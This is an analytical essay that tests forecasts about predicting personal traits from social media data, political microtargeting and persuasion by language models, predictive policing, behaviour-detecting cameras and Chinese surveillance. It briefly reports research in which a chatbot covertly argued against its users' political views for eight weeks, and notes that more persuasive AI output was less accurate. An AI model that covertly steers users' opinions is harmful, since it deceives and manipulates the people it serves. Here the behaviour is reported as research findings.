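The last step was a regression, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here the Cs are a person's scores, and α and the βs are numbers chosen to fit people whose ages are known. For traits with two values, such as sex, a similar formula gives a probability. Kosinski and colleagues fitted each formula on nine-tenths of the volunteers, predicted the trait for the other tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

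They reported AUCs for traits with two values and correlations (r) for traits that vary by degree. The last column of the table converts both to the share of pairs of people that the formula ranks correctly. The conversion from correlations assumes that the data follow a bell curve. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the formula had to tell apart | Reported figure | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
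| Black and white Americans | AUC 0.95 | 95% |
| Men and women | AUC 0.93 | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | AUC 0.88 | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | AUC 0.85 | 85% |
| Older and younger people | r = 0.75 | 77% |
| More and less open to experience | r = 0.43 | 64% |
| More and less extraverted | r = 0.40 | 63% |
| More and less intelligent | r = 0.39 | 63% |
| Parents together or separated before the person turned 21 | AUC 0.60 | 60% |
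| More and less satisfied with life | r = 0.17 | 55% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the personality results, because two random people may barely differ in openness. Even so, Likes revealed much more about the groups people belonged to than about their personality. Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that the correlation for openness was close to the 0.50 correlation between the same person's scores on two attempts at the test. But the test had only 20 questions for five traits, so that standard was easy to match.

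The 88% figure for gay men is no better than the dating-site figures for judging an individual man. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, so by the same calculation, about 15% of the men labeled gay would actually be gay. Party affiliation is easier to predict because the two American parties are similar in size. The formula would classify about 77% of Democrats and Republicans correctly, which is accurate enough for choosing which voters to canvass.

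Kosinski and colleagues warned that people could not protect themselves just by avoiding revealing pages. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked explicitly gay groups, and Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Morgan reported that Facebook made Likes private by default within weeks of the study's publication.

### Software against spouses

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared how well software and friends could judge people's personalities. 86,220 volunteers took a 100-question personality test, and Facebook friends filled in a questionnaire about some of them. The software's predictions, based on Facebook Likes, correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, and the friends' judgments at 0.49. That is equivalent to correctly picking which of two volunteers scored higher on a trait about 69% of the time for the software and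 66% for friends. Kosinski told Morgan that around 200 Likes were enough to judge someone "better than your own wife", but in the study spouses scored 0.58, slightly above the software's average, and the software needed about 300 Likes to overtake them.

The comparison also gave the software an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to the same questionnaire whose answers it had to predict, while spouses had no such practice. But the software did better than friends at predicting some things outside the questionnaire, such as substance use.

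Later reviews gave lower figures. Azucar and colleagues pooled many studies of social media data and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. A 2020 review by Marengo and Montag put the average at about 0.3. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 account for only 9% to 16% of the variation in a trait. The forecast that online traces would reveal private traits was right about sex, ethnicity and politics, but only weakly right about personality.

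### What Cambridge Analytica sold

The 2013 paper also suggested that insurers might use the predictions to tailor their advertisements, stressing security when advertising to anxious people and threats when advertising to calm ones. Kosinski and colleagues didn't test the idea, but Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy with a British parent company, was soon selling something like it.

Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said in a 2016 talk that a campaign could adapt its message to voters if it knew their personalities. He showed a gun-rights advertisement depicting a burglary, meant for "neurotic and conscientious" voters. The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

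The personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist. About 300,000 people used his quiz app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people in all. When newspapers reported this in March 2018, many commentators took Nix's sales pitch as an account of what had happened in the Trump and Brexit votes.

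Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated for three years and reviewed 700 terabytes of material. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) reported that the company had mostly used free, widely available software. The claimed 5,000 data points per person appeared to be an exaggeration. The richest dataset investigators listed had about 3,000 for each of 100 million people, and the personality data had about ten for each of 30 million. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees also doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

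The ICO also found that Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data he shared covered American voters. It suspected that some of his data had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election but could not tell which data or which campaigns. It did not try to measure whether the advertisements changed votes.

*AI, Social Media Data & Politics Collide* (Miyamoto, 2017) reports that in May 2017 Kosinski predicted there would be "no privacy at all" but questioned how much Cambridge Analytica had achieved.

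The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari again combined the claims about revealing personality and steering votes, this time for a much larger audience. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he described the study comparing computers with spouses as judges of personality, and suggested that in future American elections Facebook could know who the swing voters were and how to swing them. In later books and speeches he argued, without giving a date or a test, that anyone with enough data and computing power would know people better than they know themselves and could "hack" them.

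### Did matching the message to the person work?

Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues published the most impressive commercial results in 2017, from Facebook advertisements that reached 3.5 million people. They used Likes to identify extraverts and introverts, for instance, and wrote different advertisements for each group. Matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But the campaign for a beauty retailer led to only 390 purchases among the roughly three million people it reached, so matching could not have added as many as a hundred. Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that Facebook's software, rather than chance, had decided who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

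In a 2023 study of political messages, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested many messages to learn which worked best on whom, then used the results to choose messages for new people. Targeting raised the messages' effect by about 70%, but mainly on one of the two policies studied. Using several attributes worked no better than using one, such as ideology, as campaigns did long before Facebook existed. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News.

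Matching political advertisements to personality also has a small effect. Across four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), people found matched advertisements more persuasive than mismatched ones. In a simulation based on these results, removing a typical mismatch moved 2,490 more people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the scale. The scale measured how persuasive people found an advertisement, not whether it changed their minds. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

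### Tailored messages from language models

Until language models removed the need for a person to write each version of a message, campaigns were limited in how finely they could tailor them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four policies, using up to nine facts about each reader, such as age and party. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points on average, and a single message for everyone moved it by 6.20. Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved it by 3.12 points. The gap between the tailored and general messages could be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped, and using more facts about a reader made no clear difference.

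Other trials were more favourable to personalisation. ChatGPT's personalised messages were more persuasive than general ones across four studies with 1,788 people, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters only when it had personal details about its opponent.

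The largest trial explains much of the disagreement, because it was big enough to detect a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and never more than one point however they did it. Simply telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 that a basic instruction produced. (The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.)

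Two experiments with real money gave similar results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had about 1,300 people divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading appeals. Personalisation raised donations in one experiment, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person lowered them in the other. Appeals written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than human ones in both.

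### Why a predictable trait can be a poor lever

Tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same message. Suppose a campaign has two equally good messages, one that works better on extraverts and one that works better on introverts. Each moves opinion by 5 points on average, and the effect changes by b points for every standard deviation of extraversion. If the campaign chooses a message for each person using predictions that correlate with true extraversion at r, it gains, compared with sending everyone the same message,

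gain ≈ 0.8 × b × r

where 0.8 is the average distance from the mean on a bell curve, in standard deviations. If b is 1 and r is 0.4, the gain is 0.32 points, which raises the effect from 5 points to 5.3. Perfect knowledge of everyone's personality would raise it only to 5.8. If b is close to zero, even a perfect profile is worth almost nothing.

Hackenburg and Margetts cite several studies suggesting that a good political argument usually moves different groups by similar amounts. Tailoring a message to a trait therefore tends to add little, even when software predicts the trait well. Software may correctly identify someone as a Democrat without predicting which argument about sanctions on China will persuade that person. Tailoring can also make a message worse. Hackenburg and Margetts suspected that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of each group, which may have put some readers off.

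A persuader also has to reach people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used an AI assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed.

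The group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The subject never came up for four in ten people in the first group, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. This group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An assistant that knows its user well can't use that knowledge to persuade them about politics if they rarely discuss it.

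The most worrying evidence about real votes comes from Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. They recorded the Facebook ads a large sample of Americans saw before the 2016 election and checked official records of who voted. Among people who saw ads meant to discourage voting, 65.9% voted, compared with 67.8% of similar people who had not seen them. The gap was much larger among non-white voters in the places advertisers targeted most.

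These advertisers relied on race and location, not personality, and the study was not an experiment. The difference was no longer significant when Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political advertisements, or only with people who had seen none. Their national estimate of 4.7 million lost votes is also too high. It is about 1.9% of all voting-age Americans, so it seems to assume that they all saw the advertisements.

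Harari's forecast has come partly true. Software can guess some things about people better than their friends can, but his idea that such knowledge would be the key to swinging voters has so far proved wrong. AI has become very persuasive mainly by giving people more arguments and evidence, which doesn't require knowing much about them.

A trial could still reverse that conclusion. It would randomly give the same model a person's real data, someone else's data or no data, in ordinary use, and then measure votes or purchases instead of opinions. If real data doubled the effect, or if the gain kept growing as the model learned more, Harari would look right. The trials that varied personalisation mostly gave models a handful of facts or a few survey answers. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to a familiar assistant, but they did not vary how much it knew. None of these trials tested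 a model with years of a person's private conversations.

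## Did software learn to predict crime and spot suspicious behaviour?

Police forces also wanted software to predict what people would do, as well as infer their traits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a September 2016 report for Stanford University's long-running AI100 study of artificial intelligence, a panel of 17 researchers forecast that such tools would become routine. They wrote that cities had begun to use AI technologies for public safety and that by 2030 "the typical North American city will rely heavily upon them". The passage, reproduced in AI100's *Public Safety and Security (Annotated)* (2021), lists cameras that detect anomalies pointing to a possible crime, drones, and predictive policing. The panel also thought that machine learning made it much easier to predict where and when crimes would happen and who might commit them.

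### Predicting where crimes will happen

The best-known program for predicting the location of crimes was PredPol, whose American maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. It divided a city into boxes about 500 feet (150 metres) square and told police each day which boxes were most at risk. The method relies on two regularities in police records. Some places have more crime than others year after year, and one burglary temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In a version that the developers published in 2015, the expected number of crimes per day in a box is

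μ + Σ θω e^(−ωdᵢ)

Here μ is the box's usual rate, dᵢ is the number of days since earlier crime i in that box, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime leads to, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If μ is 0.02, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, the expected number of crimes the day after a burglary is 0.038, nearly double the usual rate. A month later it is 0.021.

The formula learns from reported crimes, and many victims never go to the police. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a US government report in which 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. White victims were less likely to have done so than black or Hispanic victims.

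Patrols also add to the records. Two neighbourhoods might each have 100 offences a year, with residents reporting 40 in each and patrols discovering another 20 wherever they go. If the patrols start in the first neighbourhood, the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the second. The software then sends the patrols back to the first, and the gap in the records never closes even though both places have the same amount of crime. This feedback matters most for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

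The AI100 panel hoped that careful use of prediction would reduce human bias. In 2021 journalists at The Markup, an American news site, examined PredPol's predictions for 38 places and found that they fell disproportionately on poorer, black and Latino neighbourhoods. A 2018 study led by one of the company's founders had already estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

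### The test in Plainfield

The Markup could test PredPol's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, because the police there had bought the software but hardly used it. When officers patrol the areas the software flags and no crime is reported, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol deterred the crime.

Between 25 February and 18 December 2018 the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, 80 a day. Each was for one type of crime in one box during a police shift of about 11 hours. The journalists set aside the 129 boxes that officers had visited and compared the rest with crime reports. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

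The low rates partly reflect how many predictions the software made. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in those ten months, about one a day. Even if each had fallen in exactly one predicted box, the success rate would have been 1.4%. The share of crimes the software predicted is more informative: 34 of 336, or 10%.

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles. One of the slightly enlarged boxes that the journalists used for matching is about 1/465 of that area, and one shift is about 1/634 of the period. With 139 robberies and serious assaults, a randomly placed prediction would have succeeded

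139 ÷ (465 × 634) = 0.05%

of the time. PredPol's rate was about 12 times as high, though for burglaries it was only two to four times as high as chance.

But random guessing is a weak baseline, because crime is so concentrated in certain places. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks, so those blocks had about 11 times the average rate. A police officer who knew Plainfield's worst streets might have done as well as the software. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another customer, reported in a 2019 thesis that many officers there believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

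Trials of whether such predictions cut crime gave mixed results. One study, co-written by PredPol's developers, found that the software picked risky places better than police analysts did and that crime fell. A trial of a different prediction method in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no reduction in property crime.

Many customers lost interest. Los Angeles, the most prominent, stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing costs. Santa Cruz, one of the earliest, banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland did so in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that a Plainfield captain said his department got rid of the software because it hardly used it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-planning product but did not buy its prediction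 code. Police can still pay a company to plan their patrols, but crime prediction is now a minor feature of a larger package.

### Predicting who will be involved

Chicago's police used software to rank everyone with an arrest record by their links to homicide victims. A first-degree link meant that police had arrested the person together with somebody who later became a victim. A second-degree link meant that police had arrested the person together with somebody who had a first-degree link. Recent arrests counted for more, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. In March 2013, after officers had reviewed the names, the police put 426 people with high scores on a "Strategic Subjects List".

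According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Jonathan Lewin, the police commander in charge, said in 2014 that it would guide police departments around the world. "This is about saving lives," he said.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list for RAND, an American research institute. In the year after the list appeared, Chicago had 405 homicides, and only three of the victims were on it. People on the list were about 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, yet more than 99% of them were not. A longer list would have included more victims, but also many more people who were not killed. About 18,000 people had at least one link to a victim, and 67 of them were among the 405 dead, or about one in 270.

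Homicides fell by about four a month when the list came in, but the decline was already under way. Saunders and colleagues found a similar drop when they assumed the list had started in October 2012 or any month after that. They also found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it.

The list did affect arrests. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for possible suspects on the list, even though the model estimated who might be killed.

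The trial provides little evidence on whether a good prevention plan would have worked, because there wasn't one. District commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and the list never came up in two-thirds of the crime briefings that the researchers watched. The model also improved. Its developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, compared with 6.8% of the original list in a year. Even so, Chicago abandoned the list in 2019. The EU's AI Act now bans software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

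### The Fragile Families Challenge

Chicago's first model used only two variables, so a richer record of people's lives might have allowed better predictions. The most thorough test of that idea took place in 2017, and *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results.

The contest used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. This gave 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. Entrants had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer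 had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organisers gave the teams the answers for half of the families and kept the rest back for scoring. That made the task easier than real forecasting, in which nobody has any answers from the future to learn from. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (squared errors of guessing the average for everyone)

so a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning.

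The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if you predicted the average for every family, and at 0.05 it was 2.5% smaller.

The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this model, and many did worse. Salganik and colleagues advised policymakers in criminal justice and child protection to check whether a complex model beats a simple one before paying for it.

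### Missing data or chance?

The 160 teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and every team did badly on the same few families. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, takes this as a sign that some people are intrinsically hard to predict, whatever the algorithm. But the teams all had the same data, so they would also have made the same mistake if the data lacked a decisive fact about a child, even one that was easy to record.

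Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, investigated by interviewing 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. Learning error is how far the software's prediction is from the true average for those people. A better algorithm or data on more families can reduce only the learning error. Recording more about each person can reduce the irreducible error, so its name is a little misleading.

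The interviews turned up several causes of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died, and she later dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75 in a term when he was studying in the basement and often playing video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. The death of Bella's father and Charles's time in the basement both came after the last survey at age nine, so no earlier questionnaire could have included them. Other useful facts existed earlier, but the surveys had left them out or recorded them only in broad categories. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much overall.

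A Dutch contest came closer to measuring how much of the problem is chance. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which adults would have a child within three years. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people, including their incomes, homes and family ties. Others used survey answers from only 1,382 people about their health, values and plans.

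The best model trained on the survey had an F1 score of 0.76, and the best trained on the registers scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which favours the survey models, but the register models did not score higher even after the researchers corrected for this. A model using only one survey question, whether and when people intended to have children, scored 0.64. A language model and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly worse than older methods. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the results.

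Sivak and colleagues then simulated the chance involved in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. With perfect information about everything else, a model would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey. Biological luck can therefore explain roughly a quarter to a half of the shortfall from a perfect score. The rest could come from missing facts, poor methods or other kinds of luck, such as meeting a new partner.

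Both explanations therefore have support, but the survey question's success is discouraging for crime prediction. The most useful missing information was people's intentions, and the police can't get an honest answer by asking people whether they plan a robbery.

Later work has also made it harder to blame the choice of outcomes for the poor predictions in the 2017 contest. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset...*, used data on the same American families to predict 484 outcomes when the children were 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. The easiest outcomes to predict were whether the child's parents were married to each other, the child's height, weight and skin colour, and household income, which mostly change slowly or predictably.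 The models predicted six years ahead, but police and social workers often need predictions only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier.

Newer methods might still do better. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, wrote out people's life events as text and trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on them. They wanted the model's general knowledge of how lives go to make up for the small size of most surveys. That might reduce learning error, but the model still couldn't predict something like a boy moving his desk to the basement.

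Software does much better with card fraud, which the AI100 panel called one of its more successful uses in law enforcement. Banks have a huge number of transactions to learn from, and customers soon report the fraudulent ones.

### Cameras that flag behaviour

Spotting trouble on camera is easier than forecasting crime, because the event is already happening. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Jay Stanley (2019) predicted that software would begin monitoring huge numbers of cameras whose footage nobody had been watching. He expected it to look for suspicious behaviour and to note people's clothing, emotions and companions. He warned that cameras "won't just record us, but will also make judgments about us", a passage quoted in Schneier (2019), *Computers and Video Surveillance*.

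Stanley was right that people could not do this work. The NZ Herald reported that the United States had tens of millions of cameras, and that its Justice Department had said a person's attention to such footage fades after about 20 minutes. France's national railway has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

Most behaviour-detecting software finds the people and objects in each frame, follows them from one frame to the next, and applies rules. It reports an intrusion if a person crosses a line drawn on the picture, a dangerous crowd if it counts too many people in an area, and an abandoned object if a bag stays still for several minutes with nobody near it. Another method learns what a scene normally looks like and flags anything unusual. That is closer to what the AI100 panel described, but most unusual behaviour is harmless, and a tester would struggle to say which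 alerts were correct.

France officially tested the rule-based method at the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed police, transport operators and towns to try it at large events until March 2025, without face recognition. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), by an independent committee set up under that law, assessed how well the software detected each event and how much the alerts helped staff.

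| Event | Detection | Usefulness to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | Satisfactory | Clearest benefit |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Satisfactory | Clearest benefit |
| Too many people in one place | Satisfactory | Limited so far |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain | Limited so far |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | Limited so far |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Limited to very uncertain |
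| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

Gun detection was also uneven. The software did best at tasks that depend only on where people are standing or walking. Fires and falls are harder to detect because a small fire can look like a lamp or a reflection, and a person who has fallen can look like one who has sat down.

The alerts led to very few interventions. They helped less where many police were already present, as they were during the Games, and where too few staff were free to respond. The committee also found it hard to count missed events, which is also a problem in assessing London's face recognition cameras. France's upper house, the Sénat, concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, although the police and transport operators had praised it. A bill for the 2030 Winter Games would resume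 the experiment, according to a report from the Assemblée nationale.

London's transport authority had already tried similar software at Willesden Green Underground station between October 2022 and September 2023. It produced more than 44,000 alerts, about 19,000 of which staff received in real time, according to documents that WIRED reported in 2024. The software looked for fare dodgers, people near the tracks, wheelchairs and signs of aggression. It sometimes mistook children following their parents through the gates for fare dodgers. The developers had too few examples of real aggression to train on, so they taught it to detect raised arms, although people also raise their arms to wave.

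### Searching footage with words

Software has improved faster at finding things in old footage than at judging people live. Axios' *AI is "awakening" surveillance cameras* (2019) reported that software could already pick out small events in recordings, but users generally had to choose from categories the developer had prepared. By 2025, American companies such as Verkada and Flock Safety were selling searches by written description. An officer can type "white van with a ladder on the roof" and get pictures of vans.

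This works much like a face search, except that developers train the model on a huge number of captioned pictures until it produces similar lists of numbers for a picture and a sentence describing it. The system can then rank stored images by how well they match the officer's words. Nobody has to decide in advance what counts as suspicious. Mistakes do little harm, because the officer can see at a glance whether the van has a ladder.

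Stanley gave no dates, so judging his timing depends on what counts as soon. If soon means within five years, by mid-2024, the forecast that public cameras everywhere would be used to judge passers-by was too early. Paris and London were still running trials with modest results, and software still can't reliably read emotions from faces. The forecast that computers would make all footage useful was right, though written searches arrived a year or so late. In 2025 Amazon's Ring and Google also began to offer written descriptions of what their customers' home cameras had recorded.

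### The 2030 forecast with four years left

The AI100 panel did not define "rely heavily". A reasonable test is whether the police in a typical city would struggle to do their normal work if the tools stopped for a week. The forecast has so far overestimated reliance on predictive policing, since Plainfield's officers could ignore the predictions for ten months without trouble. For the forecast to come true by 2030, there would have to be a new generation of tools and many cities willing to buy them again. Cameras that detect anomalies are on sale, but there is little sign that typical cities depend on them.

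The use of drones has come closer to the forecast. More than 1,500 American police, fire and emergency agencies had acquired them by 2020, according to a count by Bard College. Since 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls, often ahead of the officers, and other forces have copied them. Pilots usually still direct these flights and watch the pictures, so these forces rely on drones more than on AI.

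Searchable cameras are the most likely way for the forecast to come true. Detectives who are used to finding a van by typing a few words will not want to go back to watching hours of footage. Cities would then rely on AI mainly to solve crimes after they happen, which the panel noted in 2016 was already what cameras did best.

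## Did China's surveillance systems develop as forecast?

China's government planned surveillance on a larger scale than any Western city did, and set deadlines for some of its plans. It bought the cameras, and face recognition improved enough to make them useful. Getting thousands of offices to share their data took much longer, and the forecasts that overshot most had taken that sharing for granted.

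### Naming anyone in three seconds

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, began a project in 2015 to match any citizen's face to their identity photograph. Chen reported in 2017, in *China to build giant facial recognition database to identify any citizen*, that the ministry wanted the system to identify any of 1.3 billion people within three seconds, with about 90% accuracy. Hersey, a technology reporter in Beijing, gave the accuracy target as at least 88%. Researchers told Chen that technical limits and the size of the population were causing many difficulties, and that it was unclear when the system would be ready.

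Storing the face data was easy. Hersey reported that the data for the whole population came to about 13 terabytes, or 10 kilobytes a person, which would fit on one hard drive. Search speed depended mostly on money, because a search splits easily among machines, each comparing the new face with its own part of the database. In the American campus experiment of 2011, the software took about three seconds to search 353,234 faces. China has about 3,700 times as many people, but a ministry that buys enough machines can meet almost any time limit.

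Accuracy was harder to achieve because a bigger database contains more lookalikes. The target was probably within reach for good portraits by 2018, when the best program in NIST's tests ranked the right person first in 99.8% of searches, though those searches used a much smaller database. Street-camera pictures are far worse, and no public test has measured how often Chinese police can identify a passer-by by searching the whole population.

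Vendors and state media claimed much more. Yitu, a Chinese face recognition company, said in 2017 that its machines could pick a person out of at least two billion "in a matter of seconds", according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies' AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities*. State media later claimed that Skynet, the national camera network, could scan the whole population in one second with 99.8% accuracy. Dahlia Peterson of Georgetown University said such claims "ignore glaring technical limitations", according to Private Internet Access' *China's Sharp Eyes CCTV surveillance program redefines the Neighborhood Watch*. Even at 99.8% accuracy, scanning everyone in China once would misidentify about 2.8 million people.

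Police can look for fugitives by comparing passers-by with a short watchlist, as London's police do, without searching 1.3 billion faces. Yitu's system helped catch 567 suspects in its first three months on the Shanghai metro. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites a 2020 police newspaper report that a camera network in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive, whom officers arrested within 17 minutes. The three-second forecast had no public deadline, so its timing can't be scored. Its accuracy target now looks modest for portraits, but it remains unverified whether systems can meet it on the street.

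### Full coverage by 2020

In May 2015 China's top economic planning body and eight other departments announced that cameras would fully cover "key public areas", such as roads, by 2020 and that authorities would share the footage, according to Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015). Sharp Eyes, the programme to achieve this, added to Skynet and other earlier networks.

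The national plan set a date and a percentage for coverage, but there was no common definition of coverage. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, studied police purchasing documents and found that the meaning varied from place to place. Officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, defined "30 percent coverage" as 30 cameras per square kilometre, which makes 100 per square kilometre full coverage. Chicago's 30,000 government-run cameras in 2018, or about 50 per square kilometre, would have amounted to about 50% coverage by that standard. Beijing announced in October 2015 that it had reached 100%, five months after the plan came out.

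The spending is easier to check. ChinaFile found that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. It also counted more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) spent on Sharp Eyes in five years, or about ten yuan per person, excluding other camera programmes. China clearly built a great deal, but whether it met the target depends on which official's definition one uses.

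### How a forecast of 626 million cameras became a count

The most quoted number about Chinese surveillance came from the market research firm IHS Markit, which estimated that China had 176 million cameras in 2016 and forecast 626 million by 2020 (TechNode, *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years*, 2017). But the United States had more cameras per person in 2016, an IHS Markit analyst told The Washington Post (*In China, facial recognition is sharp end of big data drive*, 2018).

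By March 2020 the forecast was being reported as a count of existing cameras. The Diplomat, a magazine about Asia, wrote that the number of "facial recognition cameras" in China had grown from 176 million in 2017 to 626 million in 2020. The forecast was for surveillance cameras in general and had a different starting year. *China*, a research note on identity checks from the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, then repeated the magazine's sentence.

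IHS Markit's own later figures pointed to a lower number.

| Date | Cameras in China | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 176 million | Estimate |
| 2020 | 626 million | Forecast made by 2017 |
| December 2019 | about 416 million | 54% of an estimated 770 million worldwide |
| End of 2021 | about 540 million | 54% of a forecast 1 billion worldwide |

The 54% share comes from Security Today's *Study* (2019), and applying it to 2021 assumes it stayed the same. To reach 626 million on time, China would have had to add about 210 million cameras in 2020, a 50% increase. IHS Markit's 2019 forecast implied that China would still be well short a year after the deadline. The 626 million forecast was therefore probably too high, though it was right about the direction, as China's total had more than doubled in three years.

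*A World With a Billion Cameras Watching You* (Lin and Purnell, 2019) reported a forecast that there would be a billion cameras worldwide by the end of 2021. This is plausible, since it required 230 million more cameras in two years and IHS Markit had put worldwide sales at 98 million in 2017 alone. But some new cameras replace old ones, so sales would have had to keep growing.

Nobody has counted the cameras in China or the world. IHS Markit tracked annual shipments, but estimating a total from them requires assuming how long a camera lasts. At 100 million sales a year, 500 million cameras would be in use worldwide if each lasted five years, and 800 million if each lasted eight. Even the sales figures are doubtful. Hikvision, China's largest camera maker, claimed to produce more than 260,000 cameras a day, or 95 million a year, which would have been nearly the whole world market by IHS Markit's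 count. IPVM's *Number Of Video Cameras Sold + Hikvision Manufactured Number* called independent verification "extremely hard".

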